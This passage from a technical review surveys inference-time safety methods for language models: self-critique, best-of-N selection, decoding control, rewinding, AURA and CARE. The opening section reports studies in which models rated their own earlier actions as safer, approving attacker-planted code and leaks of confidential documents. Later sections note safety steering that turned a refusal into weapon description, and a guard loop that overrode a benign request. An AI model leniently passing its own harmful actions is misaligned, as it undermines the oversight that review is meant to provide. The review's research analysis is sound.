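In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in judgements of risk. They asked ten models to rate code changes and actions such as forwarding an email. The models often rated the same action as safer when it appeared in their own earlier turn than when a user presented it in a new conversation. In one setting, this made them five times as likely to approve code that followed instructions an attacker had planted. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak was its own previous action. More reasoning did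 not reliably reduce the bias. Merely telling a model that it had written the text had little effect, so the text's position in the conversation matters more than its stated authorship.

The bias was also strongest for actions the model had just generated. So a developer who tests a reviewer on a fixed set of examples written by people or other models will overestimate how well it reviews its own work.

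A related problem is self-preference, where a model choosing between texts favours its own. Khullar and colleagues cite earlier work in which models did this, apparently because their own writing was more predictable to them. The models also favoured writing by closely related models, so a critic from the same family may be too lenient. Even unrelated models can miss the same cases.

An easy precaution is to start a new conversation for the review and present the draft as text from elsewhere, as *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends. This can remove the effect of the draft appearing to be the model's own work, but it doesn't give the model knowledge it lacks. Chacón Menke and Tan gave each draft to the reviewer as quoted text, usually with a new system prompt, and Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 still missed much of the harm. Both models did well on multiple-choice questions about safety, which suggests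 that they knew more than they applied in open-ended critiques.

### Where critique helps

The 2024 survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* concluded that self-correction works when the model has reliable outside feedback or when developers have a large amount of training data for it. In later results on reasoning tasks, self-correction also worked better when the model could check its answer against explicit rules.

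*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) tests self-critique on Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. The critique prompt lists the conditions for each move, and the model checks its plan one move at a time. Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate rose from 49.8% to 89.3% without outside feedback. Gemma 2 27B, a weaker model, did not improve on this puzzle. The Gemini result supports using specific criteria rather than a general request to look for harm, although safety policies are rarely as exact as the rules of Blocksworld.

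Critique can also help more when first answers are often wrong. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Inference-Time Self-Reflection and Cost-Bounded Early Stopping*, tested a self-reflection loop that ends when the model confirms its answer. Accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points on competition mathematics, where only 26.2% of first answers were correct, and by 4.2 points on school mathematics. Accuracy did not measurably improve on a mixed set of reasoning questions.

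A separately trained critic can do better still. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a model to criticise and another to answer and revise. At first they rewarded the critic only for the outcome of the revision. Depending on the exact reward, the critic became either too cautious, leaving wrong answers alone, or too aggressive, leading the other model to change correct ones. They solved this by first rewarding the critic for judging correctly whether an answer was right, and then for useful advice.

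Qwen2.5-7B scored 45.7% on the MATH test set without a critic, 51.8% with a critic trained only on example critiques, and 58.4% with a critic trained using the full method. The fully trained critic judged 85.2% of answers correctly, compared with 67.6% for the simpler one. On a set of algebra questions, the simpler critic lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 59.5%. Both critics started from the same model as the writer, so the improvement came from the training and not from a different model's knowledge. A safety critic could likewise pass harmful drafts or spoil harmless ones.

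### Critique or more drafts

A critique and a revision use computation that could have gone into further drafts, so a comparison with a single draft overstates the benefit of self-critique. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) compared methods on mathematics problems, matching the total number of tokens each generated. The alternative to self-critique was to solve each problem several times and return the most common answer. The models were Qwen2.5 versions with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, none of them trained for critique.

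In 36 comparisons with repeated sampling, no method was reliably better, and in ten the method was reliably worse. With the largest model, Self-Refine scored 88.7% on school mathematics and repeated sampling scored 92.3%. On harder problems, the scores were 66.7% and 73.0%. In another method, Reflexion, the model's assessment of its own answer determines whether it tries again. The smallest model labelled all its answers correct, so it never made a second attempt. A safety loop that relies on the model to flag its own drafts could fail in the same way, and the failure would not be visible in the final text.

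Other results on reasoning tasks conflict. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that separate attempts worked better than successive ones on 30 competition problems. Among successive attempts, a plain "Please re-answer" worked better than asking the model to find and fix its mistakes. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) instead found that successive attempts worked better at equal computation for GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and Kimi-K2, without extra training.

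Critique can outperform repeated sampling when models are trained for it. Xi and colleagues report that K rounds of response, critique and refinement beat 3K separate samples on MATH, although this counts only the computation used to answer, not to train the critic. *PAG* (2025) reports a fourfold saving for a small model trained to correct itself.

These comparisons all measure accuracy on problems with a single right answer, not the harmfulness of responses. Majority voting, the popular baseline, cannot be applied directly to free-form responses because they rarely match closely enough to count votes. For safety, the natural alternative is best-of-N with a reward model.

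Whether best-of-three sampling or a critique loop works better seems to depend on the prompt. Suppose that a draft, a critique and a revision take about as much compute as three drafts, and that the critic and the reward model each detect 90% of harmful drafts. Suppose also that the reward model scores the harmful drafts it misses the same as safe ones, that revision fixes 80% of the harmful drafts the critic detects, and that the loop makes 0.5% of harmless drafts harmful. If 30% of drafts are harmful, best-of-three returns a harmful response 6% of the time and the critique loop about 9%. If an adversarial prompt makes 95% of drafts harmful, best-of-three returns a harmful response 87% of the time, because it seldom has a safe draft to choose, and the critique loop about 27%.

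## Decoding control: steering text as it is written

Best-of-N and self-critique work on complete drafts. Decoding control acts while the model is still choosing tokens, so it can steer an answer away from harm after a bad opening. This requires evaluating unfinished text.

### Judging an unfinished answer

A reward model learns to score complete responses, so its score for half a sentence may mean little. "People make this gas by" could begin a set of instructions or a warning about a common accident. A useful score for a prefix (the text so far) has to predict how the answer will end.

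Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, use a value function for this. The value V of a prefix is the average reward of the finished responses that the original model would write from that point. If the reward is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one, V is the probability that the answer will end up safe. It is also the average of the values one token later, weighted by each token's probability pᵢ:

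V(prefix) = Σᵢ pᵢ · V(prefix + token i)

The simplest way to train a value function is to have the model write many complete responses, score each one, and train a network to predict the final score from every prefix. A prefix that sometimes leads to a good response and sometimes to a bad one gets a value in between. Mudgal and colleagues also propose a version that uses the equation above. The network learns to match the weighted average of its own predictions one token ahead, and uses the actual reward only at the end of the response. This version can learn from responses that a different model wrote.

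An ordinary reward model, which scores whole answers, is poor at guiding individual tokens. Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models...*, used such models this way with a method called ARGS. In one test with Vicuna 7B, ARGS had an average reward of −11.97, compared with −1.78 for best-of-N with the same reward model. The researchers attribute the gap to the mismatch between whole-answer scores and single tokens. Best-of-N also chose from 1,024 drafts, which must account for some of the gap. But RE-Control, a method with a trained value function, scored higher than ARGS in nine of twelve tests, which supports their explanation.

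Trained value functions make mistakes too. In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to estimate V from the generating model's activations. They tested it on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of conversations about helpfulness and harm. With a threshold of 0.5 on its average score, the probe missed 30% of unsafe responses over the first quarter of the response and 31% over the last quarter, so extra text did not help.

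### One token, four methods

Contrastive decoding runs a second, deliberately unsafe model on the same text and subtracts part of its token scores. If zᵢ is the original model's score for token i and uᵢ is the unsafe model's, the new score is

sᵢ = zᵢ − α·uᵢ

where α sets the strength. Tokens that the unsafe model favours lose the most. Implementations usually consider only tokens that the original model finds plausible, because a nonsensical token can also score very low with the unsafe model and so gain from the subtraction.

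Reward-guided decoding adds a term instead. In *ARGS* (2024), Khanov, Burapacheep and Li take the k likeliest tokens, append each to the text, and score the result with a reward model r:

sᵢ = zᵢ + w·r(prefix + token i)

The system then picks the highest-scoring token or samples among them. Controlled decoding uses a value function and multiplies each token's probability:

new pᵢ ∝ pᵢ · exp(λ·V(prefix + token i))

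Multiplying a token's probability by an exponential is the same as adding the exponent to its score, so the two methods are closely related. Mudgal and colleagues prove that their formula gives the best trade-off at each token between higher value and lower KL divergence from the original model.

A filter uses the value only to accept or reject. Tokens with a value below a threshold c get a probability of zero, and the rest keep their relative chances:

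new pᵢ = pᵢ / Z if V(prefix + token i) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise

Here Z is the total probability of the tokens that pass. Rewinding, the fourth method, does not change the probabilities. If a check finds a problem at token t, the system returns to an earlier token s and samples again from there.

Suppose a model has written "With bleach and ammonia in the same cupboard, you could" and has three candidates for the next token. The figures in this example are invented.

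| Next token | Original probability | Unsafe model's probability | Value | Contrastive (α = 0.5) | Controlled decoding (λ = 2) | Filter (c = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| combine | 50% | 80% | 0.40 | 26% | 26% | 0% |
| separate | 30% | 10% | 0.95 | 44% | 46% | 60% |
| label | 20% | 10% | 0.90 | 30% | 28% | 40% |

If ARGS used these values as rewards and always took the top token, it would choose "separate" for any w above about 0.93 and "combine" for any smaller w. Rewinding would let the model write "combine" and continue, and a check might accept the sentence if it became "combine them in one labelled box, lids tightly shut". The filter would never allow that sentence, although 40% of the answers that begin with "combine" end safely.

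Steering strength needs tuning. On HH-RLHF, ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56% over always choosing the most likely token, though Khanov and colleagues measured this with the same reward model they used for steering. As they increased the steering weight w, the reward rose and then fell, and very large weights made answers less relevant to the prompt.

Mudgal and colleagues also steer in blocks, by sampling several short continuations, keeping the one with the highest value, and repeating. This reached the same reward as best-of-N with up to ten times fewer samples. However, the shift away from the original model builds up with every block. Choosing among four complete drafts can make a response at most four times as likely as before, but choosing among four continuations in each of ten blocks can make it up to 4¹⁰ (about a million) times as likely. Keeping the number of candidates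 small therefore protects much less against over-optimisation than it does in best-of-N.

### Earlier methods

Several of these ideas predate chat models. PPLM (2020) used a classifier to nudge the model's activations at each step towards text with a chosen property. FUDGE (2021) trained a classifier to predict from a prefix whether the finished text would have the property, and used its predictions to reweight the next token. DExperts (2021) added the scores of a small model trained on desirable text and subtracted those of one trained on undesirable text. *SafeDecoding* (2024) compared the original model with a safety-tuned expert, and cut the success rates of four kinds of attack on Vicuna from 88–100% to at most 4%. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) describes SafeInfer, which adds a safety vector to the model's activations and then combines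 token distributions from different models. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) lists the common drawbacks of decoding-time methods as extra computation, less useful answers and poor transfer between models. Controlled decoding partly avoids the transfer problem, since its value function also worked with a model it had not been trained on.

### Value-filtered decoding

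Einbinder and colleagues designed their filter to leave safe answers unchanged. The model draws one token, and the system keeps it if the probe's estimate of V is at least the threshold c. Otherwise, the model draws up to 39 more candidates, and the system keeps the first that passes. If none passes, the system uses the candidate with the highest estimate, so a bad answer can still continue.

The threshold controls how often the filter interferes with an answer that would have been safe. If p is the share of the model's answers to a prompt that are safe, and the values are exact, the chance of interfering with a safe answer is at most

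[c / (1 − c)] × [(1 − p) / p]

The proof tracks the odds of harm, (1 − V)/V, as the model writes. Among answers that end safely, the expected next value of these odds equals their current value. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative quantity with this property has at most a 1 in m chance of ever growing m-fold. With p = 0.9, the odds start at 0.11. V falls below a threshold of c = 0.3 only when the odds exceed 2.33, which is 21 times their starting value. At most one safe answer in 21, or 4.8%, will therefore trigger the filter. For a prompt where only half the answers are safe, the bound is 43%.

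In practice, the values are only estimates, so the researchers set c by conformal calibration, a way of choosing thresholds from past examples. They take a sample of safe answers from the original model and record the lowest value the probe gives at any point in each one. They then raise c as far as they can while keeping the share of answers that dip below it within a target, α. With 860 safe answers and α = 5%, 42 may fall below the threshold. The chance of interfering with a new safe answer is then at most α on average, provided that new prompts resemble the calibration prompts. This guarantee holds however bad the probe is, but it doesn't limit how much harm remains. A bad probe forces the threshold down, so the filter catches less harm.

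The tests used HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF and BeaverTails, a set of questions and answers labelled for harm. Without the filter, 84% of answers were safe on HH-RLHF and 86% on BeaverTails. The table shows the results with the filter.

| Target α | HH-RLHF: safe | Helpful | Unchanged | BeaverTails: safe | Helpful | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% | 86.5% | 57.0% | 85.2% |
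| 25% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% | 85.5% | 55.5% | 69.2% |
| 45% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% | 90.0% | 56.0% | 48.2% |
| 65% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% | 92.5% | 51.0% | 31.0% |
| 85% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% | 95.0% | 47.0% | 15.0% |

At α = 5% the filter changed few answers and did not measurably improve safety. To reduce unsafe answers on HH-RLHF from 16% to 6.5%, the researchers had to let the filter interfere with up to 45% of safe answers. This interference is milder than a false refusal because the user still gets an answer, which may be just as good. The falls in helpfulness are hard to interpret because most are within the margin of error and the judge counted any refusal as unhelpful, even a refusal to help with a crime.

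That judge, Llama 3.1-8B, also supplied the labels used to train the probe, so the results partly measure how well the filter learned that model's judgments. The researchers agreed with the judge on 256 of 280 sampled answers.

They compared the filter with ARGS, controlled decoding and CARDS, which is more likely to accept a candidate if its value is close to or above a rising target. All four methods used the same probe. On HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, the filter's answers stayed much closer in meaning to the original answers than the other methods' did at the same level of safety. Its trade-off between safety and helpfulness was about as good as theirs and sometimes better. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the filter had no advantage in helpfulness, but its answers still stayed closer to the originals.

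In another test, the researchers added random noise to the value estimates. The filter produced a larger share of safe answers than controlled decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons. However, controlled decoding ran at λ = 0.2, the gentlest of the five settings in the main tests, which weakens this evidence for the filter.

### Why frequent intervention damages safe answers

The four methods differed most clearly when the original answer was already safe. On those prompts, ARGS, CARDS and controlled decoding reduced safety, helpfulness and similarity, while the filter caused no significant decline. When the original answer was unsafe, all four did about equally well.

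Reweighting methods change the probabilities even when every option is safe. Suppose the three tokens in the earlier example all lead to safe answers, with values of 0.97, 0.99 and 0.98. Controlled decoding at λ = 2 lowers the first token's probability from 50% to 49.2%, while a filter with a threshold of 0.5 leaves it unchanged. If a shift this small happened at each of 300 tokens, there would be about a 91% chance of at least one different token, and every token after it would then have a different context.

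In the tests, the three reweighting and resampling methods changed every answer, partly because of random sampling. Controlled decoding draws 40 candidates and picks among them, so it would usually produce a different answer even with λ set to zero.

When steering changes a safe answer, the new answer may be no worse, but it cannot be safer and might be harmful. Critique loops that spoil good drafts have the same problem. If 84% of answers are safe and steering makes 3% of those unsafe, the share of unsafe answers rises by 2.5 percentage points. A method that repaired three quarters of the unsafe answers would lose about a fifth of its benefit this way.

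The filter can also turn a safe answer into an unsafe one. In one example from Einbinder and colleagues, a user asked about making a petrol bomb, and the original answer was a refusal that suggested safe alternatives. The filter changed a word partway through, and the new continuation began to describe the device. With exact values, filtering can never lower the average safety of answers to a prompt, but it can still make individual answers less safe.

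### Rewinding

Rewinding allows a check to run later, when there is more text to judge. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained models to rewind themselves. A model trained this way produces a special reset token when its answer becomes unsafe, then starts again. The system removes the abandoned answer from what the user sees, but the model can still read it, which may help it avoid the same mistake.

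On 1,033 harmful prompts, adding resets to the training cut unsafe answers from 5.2% to 1.5% for Llama 3-8B and from 10.8% to 6.1% for Gemma 2-2B. Llama used the reset token on only 0.2% of the prompts after training on examples of resets, but on 49.9% after further training on pairs of better and worse responses. The Llama model trained without resets gave unsafe answers to only 5.2% of the prompts, so many of the resets must have discarded harmless text. On ordinary tests of helpfulness, the models almost never reset.

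Starting again makes sense when the whole answer is harmful, but *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) argues that it is wasteful when a single toxic phrase appears after pages of good text, and proposes going back to replace only that phrase. Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) simplify this in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, where the model outputs the type of violation and the number of tokens to delete, then continues. If users see text as it is generated, the system has to hold back recent tokens, as CARE does with its buffer.

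To train the model, Sel and colleagues insert harmful passages into good answers, so they know where the model should return to and have a safe continuation. They then use reinforcement learning with a language model as critic. The reward is +1 for a safe answer or a successful correction, −0.2 for a failed correction, −0.5 for a needless deletion and −1 for harm left uncorrected. The penalty for needless deletion discourages the model from rewinding whenever it is unsure.

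Across five Gemma and Llama models, the success rate of one family of attacks fell from 68–81% to 3–7%. The inserted-passage training accounted for nearly all of this drop and by itself lowered the rate to 3–6%. Ordinary reinforcement learning without rewinding left it at 61% or higher.

### C-SafeGen

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) uses a separate guard model to decide whether to rewind, and adds a statistical certificate. The system divides the answer into claims, which are roughly sentences. A claim ends once it has reached a minimum length and the generating model gives a high enough probability to a full stop, a line break or a similar token. The system therefore doesn't need another language model to find the boundaries.

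At each boundary, the guard model reads the prompt and the answer so far and gives a score for "safe" and for each category of harm. The system rewinds to the previous boundary if

G(safe) − highest G(harm category) ≤ α_b

Suppose the guard model gives 0.7 to "safe" and 0.2 to "violence", the highest-scoring harm category. The margin is 0.5, so the system keeps the claim if the threshold α_b is 0.4 and rewrites it if α_b is 0.6. A higher α_b is stricter, and at 1 the formula would reject every claim. If the language model keeps producing claims that fail, the system adds noise to the model's stored internal state to get more varied continuations.

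To compute the certificate, the method runs the whole procedure on a set of calibration prompts and averages the guard model's risk score, 1 − G(safe). The true average could be higher than the sample average, so the method uses standard probability bounds to compute an upper limit. If the average risk on 500 prompts is 5%, the limit at 95% confidence is roughly 7.5%. More calibration prompts bring the limit closer to the measured average. A developer can also test several values of α_b and certify those whose limit stays below a chosen risk, using a stricter confidence level for each test to account for the number of tests.

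The proof by Kang and colleagues limits the average risk, although they state the theorem as if it limited the risk of each response. An average of 7.5% can still include a few prompts that produce harm every time. The proof also assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts. Attackers can break that assumption by searching for prompts unlike any in the calibration sample, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that such shifts may compromise safety.

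Rewriting claim by claim does not generally give the same distribution of answers as generating complete answers and discarding the unsafe ones, contrary to a separate theorem. The theorem assumes that an answer with an unsafe beginning can never become safe, which would be wrong for an answer that quotes a dangerous myth and then corrects it. Even with that assumption, the two distributions can differ. Suppose a model is equally likely to open with A or B, both harmless, and that 90% of continuations after A are safe but only 10% after B. If unsafe complete answers are discarded, 90% of the remaining answers begin with A. Rewriting claim by claim accepts either opening and then retries the continuation until it is safe, so only half the answers begin with A. The certificate does not depend on this theorem, because it is based on measurements of the answers the procedure produces.

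In tests on two Llama 3.1 models with adversarial prompts, C-SafeGen had lower measured and certified risk than the five alternatives, which included SafeDecoding and best-of-N with ten drafts. It took about 7 seconds per answer, compared with more than 40 for best-of-N. Every setting that the researchers certified for a 10% risk limit stayed below it. They did not report helpfulness or false refusals, so a method that refused most prompts could have done equally well.

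The certificate also depends on the guard model's accuracy, because "risk" here means that model's own score. Rewinding removes the claims that the model scores as risky, so any harm it misses gets through, as in best-of-N when missed drafts tie with safe ones. With the figures from that example, the measured risk would be close to zero, but about 4% of the answers would still be harmful. A larger calibration set would make the certificate tighter but would not reveal these harmful answers. To certify a limit on actual harm, the developer would need people, or a more reliable judge, to label the calibration answers. The same probability bounds would then apply to those labels.

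## Two systems that combine the three checks

Best-of-N helps only if the model sometimes writes a safe draft, and rewinding helps only if the model finds a better continuation on its next try. Self-critique could make both more likely, because the model describes what was wrong with its last attempt before trying again. AURA (August 2025) adds a critique to the prompt before best-of-N, while CARE (September 2025) adds one to the response after a rewind.

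Neither system contains all three checks. The abstract of *AURA* mentions safety-aware decoding, but the system only ranks complete responses and never changes or rejects individual tokens. CARE has critique and decoding control, but uses a guard model instead of a reward model.

### AURA: critique before selection

AURA is designed to catch answers that contain no obviously harmful wording but help someone do something dangerous. One of the paper's examples is an assistant that tells a driver to reply to a text message immediately.

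The system starts with a description of a situation and a question about it. The generating model writes two drafts, each a chain of up to seven short reasoning steps. The same model then compares the drafts for safety, explains what is wrong with them and writes an improved answer. The system adds both drafts, the critique and the improved answer to the original prompt, and the model writes N new responses from this longer prompt. A process reward model called AffordRanker scores every step of each response, and the system returns the response with the highest score.

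If cⱼ and sⱼ are the scores for the coherence and safety of step j, a response with t steps scores

score = (1/t) Σⱼ (cⱼ + sⱼ)

Choosing the response with the highest total only works if high scores mean good steps. The paper is inconsistent about this and in one place defines a 1 as an error, which would make the highest-scoring response the worst one. The system as built presumably gives good steps higher scores, since its responses became safer.

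Adding the two scores lets a high coherence score offset a low safety score. Suppose two responses have seven steps each. One is fully coherent but has a dangerous step, and the other is safe but has two steps that don't follow from the rest. If good steps score 1, bad ones score 0, and each score is averaged over the steps, the dangerous response totals 13/7, or 1.86, and the safe one 12/7, or 1.71, so the system would return the dangerous one. The coherence score also adds little to the detection of unsafe steps. Detection reached an F1 score of 0.82 with both scores and 0.81 with the safety score alone, where F1 counts both misses and false alarms and 1 is perfect.

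### AffordRanker's training data

The researchers built a dataset, SituationAfford, from 186 unsafe scenes in an existing safety benchmark and 2,369 descriptions of what people can do with everyday objects. A language model expanded each into a scene of about 250 words involving at least two human activities. For every scene, the researchers generated questions about ordinary goals, damage to property and physical harm. In one scene, a driver is drifting towards oncoming traffic and the question is how he can adjust the radio. A good response says he should first return to his lane and pull over.

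After filtering, the dataset had 7,506 questions and 15,011 responses. GPT-4o labelled each step for coherence and safety, and a language-model judge removed responses with two or more labels that it flagged as wrong. The researchers then trained AffordRanker, a version of Qwen2.5-7B, on 80% of the responses. Paid annotators checked a sample, but they rated whole questions and responses, not the step labels used to train AffordRanker.

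On held-out steps, AffordRanker was much better at detecting danger than the strongest alternative, a cost model from the Safe RLHF project, which scored 0.65. But AffordRanker erred more often where mistakes are most serious, misjudging over 28% of sampled cases about physical harm, compared with under 12% of those about ordinary goals. One step it wrongly passed as safe involved hiking on an exposed ridge in a thunderstorm.

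### Whether AURA's parts work better together

The main ablation (a test that removes one component at a time) averages results over five models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The "safety rate" is the share of responses that another language model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, judged at least as safe as a reference response from SituationAfford.

| Arrangement | Candidates | Safety rate | Gain (points) |
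|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 1 | 22% | – |
| Reward model only | not stated | 26% | 4 |
| Critique only | – | 38% | 16 |
| Both | 2 | 48% | 26 |
| Both | 4 | 60% | 38 |
| Both | 8 | 65% | 43 |

The separate gains add up to 20 points, well below the full system's gains of 26 points with two candidates and 43 with eight. Multiplying error rates leads to the same conclusion. The reward model alone reduced the unsafe share from 78% to 74%. If it had removed the same proportion of the 62% that remained unsafe after critique, the combination would have reached a safety rate of only 41%.

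For most questions, the model may never have written a safe draft unprompted, which left the reward model no safe draft to select. If the 22% came from questions that the model always answered safely, and it never answered the others safely, even a perfect scorer could not have raised the rate. A critique could lead the model to write a mixture of safe and unsafe drafts for some of the other questions, and selection would then help.

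The missing candidate count makes this harder to confirm. If every question had the same 22% chance of a safe draft, a perfect scorer would reach 39% with two candidates and 86% with eight. A result of 26% would therefore be a modest failure if there were two candidates, but a severe one if there were eight. The paper also gives two sampling temperatures, 0.7 and 0. All the candidates would be identical at a temperature of 0, so the full system must have used 0.7, but it is less clear that every arm did.

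The systems compared also used different amounts of computation. With eight candidates, the full system generates two drafts, a critique with an improved answer, and eight new responses. That is about eleven rounds of generation, plus up to 56 step scores, compared with one round for the model alone and three or four for critique alone. A fair comparison would give the reward-only arm eleven candidates. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) describes a more careful design for studying critique. It compares critique and revision with sampling more answers at each compute budget, and it includes a version that reuses a randomly chosen critique.

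AURA's second ablation does state the number of candidates, which is eight for the reward-only arm. It uses two sets of harmful multi-turn conversations, CoSafe and STREAM, along with SituationAfford. GPT-4o scored each response from 1 to 10 for safety, and any score below 5 counted as a successful attack. The last column shows the attack success rate that would result if the reward model removed the same proportion of harmful responses with critique as without it.

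| Attack success | Model alone | Reward model only | Critique only | Both | Expected for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSafe | 17% | 13% | 10% | 9% | 7.6% |
| STREAM | 18% | 14% | 11% | 10% | 8.6% |
| SituationAfford | 42% | 35% | 28% | 24% | 23.3% |

Here the joint gain is smaller than the sum of the separate gains on all three sets. On CoSafe, for example, the separate reductions add up to 11 points, but the full system achieved 8. On each of the outside benchmarks, combining critique with the reward model and eight candidates lowered attack success by only one point more than critique alone.

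Both ablations include SituationAfford and the same five models, but the safety rate suggests that the two checks strongly reinforce each other, while GPT-4o's scores suggest that they partly duplicate each other. The standards differ because the judge for the safety rate had to consider coherence as well as danger, and whether the response included a warning if the reference did. AffordRanker learned from data built to the same pattern, so it may favor features that raise the safety rate but have little effect on GPT-4o's scores. The references are also a weak standard for safety, since about 45% of the steps in the dataset are labeled unsafe. A safety rate of 65% therefore doesn't mean that 65% of the responses were safe.

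The attack results do contain a useful comparison of critique with best-of-N. The researchers write that the reward model was more effective than critique on CoSafe and STREAM, but in their table critique did better on every set and used roughly half as many rounds of generation. In Mirzaei's mathematics tests, repeated sampling did at least as well as critique. The difference may come from how often the first draft fails. AffordRanker's training on physical hazards may also have made it a poor judge of the outside conversations.

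People preferred the full AURA system's response to the model's unaided one in 81% of 100 pairs. They did not compare the full system with critique alone, so their judgments support AURA as a whole but do not show how much each part contributes. The tests also did not measure false refusals.

### CARE: critique after a rewind

CARE addresses the damage that constant steering does to harmless answers. Its pilot study applied contrastive decoding to every token that Qwen2.5-7B wrote in reply to prompts from BeaverTails. The unsafe model used for contrast was an uncensored version of Qwen instructed to obey any command. As the steering strength α rose from 0 to 1, harmful responses fell from 12.28% to 6.55%, but quality fell to 0.01 on a scale where 50 means that GPT-4o, acting as judge, found the responses as good as its own. Even for responses that had been safe without steering, the quality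 score fell from 64.5 to nearly zero.

CARE therefore leaves the text alone until a guard model flags it. The system keeps the latest 40 tokens in a buffer that the user can't see. After every 20 new tokens, the guard model checks the prompt and the whole response so far, including the buffer. If it flags the text, the system deletes the buffer and restores the generating model's internal state to what it was before the buffered tokens.

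The system then shows the model the prompt and its flagged response, and asks it for a brief self-criticism that begins with an apology. This step, called introspection, fills the start of the empty buffer. If room remains, the model continues the answer from there. The guard model checks the new text, and the system makes up to five attempts. If all five fail, generation continues anyway.

The user sees the apology but not the deleted text. In one published example, a user asks how to make a walkway slippery. The model suggests sprinkling water on it, breaks off to apologise, and then explains how to make a walkway less slippery. Someone setting up an obstacle course would have got the opposite of what they asked for. In another example, about finding out where an acquaintance lives, the answer contains three apologies.

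The researchers also used the rewinding loop with ordinary resampling, contrastive decoding and ARGS. The table gives the strongest setting of each steering method.

| Method | Harmful responses | Quality | Average wait (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding on every token | 6.55% | 0.01 | – |
| ARGS on every token | 11.59% | 53.12 | – |
| Rewind and sample again | 10.06% | 58.34 | 66.2 |
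| Rewind, then ARGS | 6.59% | 56.20 | 61.1 |
| Rewind, then contrastive decoding | 4.57% | 49.63 | 57.7 |
| Rewind, then a fixed apology | 6.09% | 55.24 | 54.2 |
| Rewind, then a critique with no set opening | 5.79% | 54.72 | 58.3 |
| Rewind, then full introspection | 4.53% | 55.95 | 57.1 |

Applying contrastive decoding only after an alarm raised its quality score from 0.01 to 49.63 and further reduced harmful responses. Introspection was about equally safe and scored six points higher on quality.

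Rewinding alone removed only 18% of the harmful responses, compared with 63% for the full method. A model that has begun a harmful answer tends to return to it, so the text it is given after the rewind matters more than the chance to try again.

Much of the critique's benefit came from its opening words. The fixed apology, which contains no analysis of the response, accounted for 72% of the improvement from rewinding alone to full introspection. The full method also worked when "wait" replaced the apology, with 4.44% of responses harmful. Similarly, Tsui found that the word "Wait" removed most of the blind spot models have for their own errors.

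Compared with rewinding alone, adding the opening phrase lowered the harmful share by 4.0 points, adding the request for self-criticism lowered it by 4.3, and adding both lowered it by 5.5. The researchers describe the two as synergistic, but the combined reduction is smaller than the sum of the separate ones, so their effects overlap more than they reinforce each other. The ablation did not test self-criticism without a guard model and a rewind, so it cannot show whether critique and decoding control together achieve more than the sum of their separate effects.

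### The guard model that also keeps score

The same classifier, a 13-billion-parameter model trained for HarmBench, triggers CARE's rewinds and labels which final responses are harmful. This gives every rewinding method an advantage over the always-on versions, because rewinding repeats until the classifier used for scoring no longer flags the text. Harm that the classifier misses triggers no rewind and isn't counted in the results.

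It also affects what the remaining 4.53% means. These are mainly cases where the guard model could detect the harm but the retries failed to remove it. The researchers suggest a fixed refusal after the last attempt. That would reduce the measured rate to almost zero by construction, however much harm the classifier misses.

The other measurements have similar limits. GPT-4o wrote the responses used as the quality standard and also judged the comparisons. The tests covered one generating model and one dataset, whose prompts are mostly about sensitive subjects. A quality score averaged over such prompts is weak evidence of how often CARE would interrupt an ordinary conversation.

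### How long the user waits

CARE's measure of delay counts the tokens that the system generates while the user waits. With a buffer of b tokens and r retries, the wait is

wait = b × (1 + r)

With a 40-token buffer, a response that needs no retry has a wait of 40 tokens. Introspection averaged 57.1 tokens, or 0.43 retries per response. Many responses needed no retries and a few needed several. A response that needed all five would have a wait of 240 tokens. The measure leaves out the guard model's running time, even though that model is nearly twice the size of the one it checks.

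A variant that uses less compute rewinds once, applies contrastive decoding to the rest of the response and makes no further checks. At the strongest setting, it produced fewer harmful responses than the full loop (3.54% against 4.57%) but had lower quality (45.4 against 49.6). At the next strongest setting, it was worse on both measures. The reported wait of 39.9 tokens seems to exclude the rewind itself, since the formula gives 40 for a response with no rewind.

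The researchers also compared larger buffers with more retries. Extra retries stopped reducing the rate of harmful responses at about 4.5%, while larger buffers brought it down to about 1% at an average wait of 120 tokens. A larger buffer lets the system remove more of the text that leads towards harm. But the largest buffer in this test held 60 tokens and the system allowed one retry, so an average of 120 would mean that it rewound every response. That is hard to reconcile with a method meant to intervene selectively, and the 1% figure needs confirmation.

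### A second test of CARE

In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) reran CARE with a different guard model, one that classifies each token as it arrives and so doesn't have to reread the response at every check. They used Qwen3-4B to generate the responses and kept the same buffer and retry limit. Two judges other than the guard model assessed safety.

| Qwen3-4B | Safe (Qwen3-235B) | Safe (WildGuard) | Quality | Average wait (tokens) |
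|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 47.5% | 64.7% | 50.0 | – |
| Without reasoning, with CARE | 85.7% | 95.7% | 66.4 | 70.1 |
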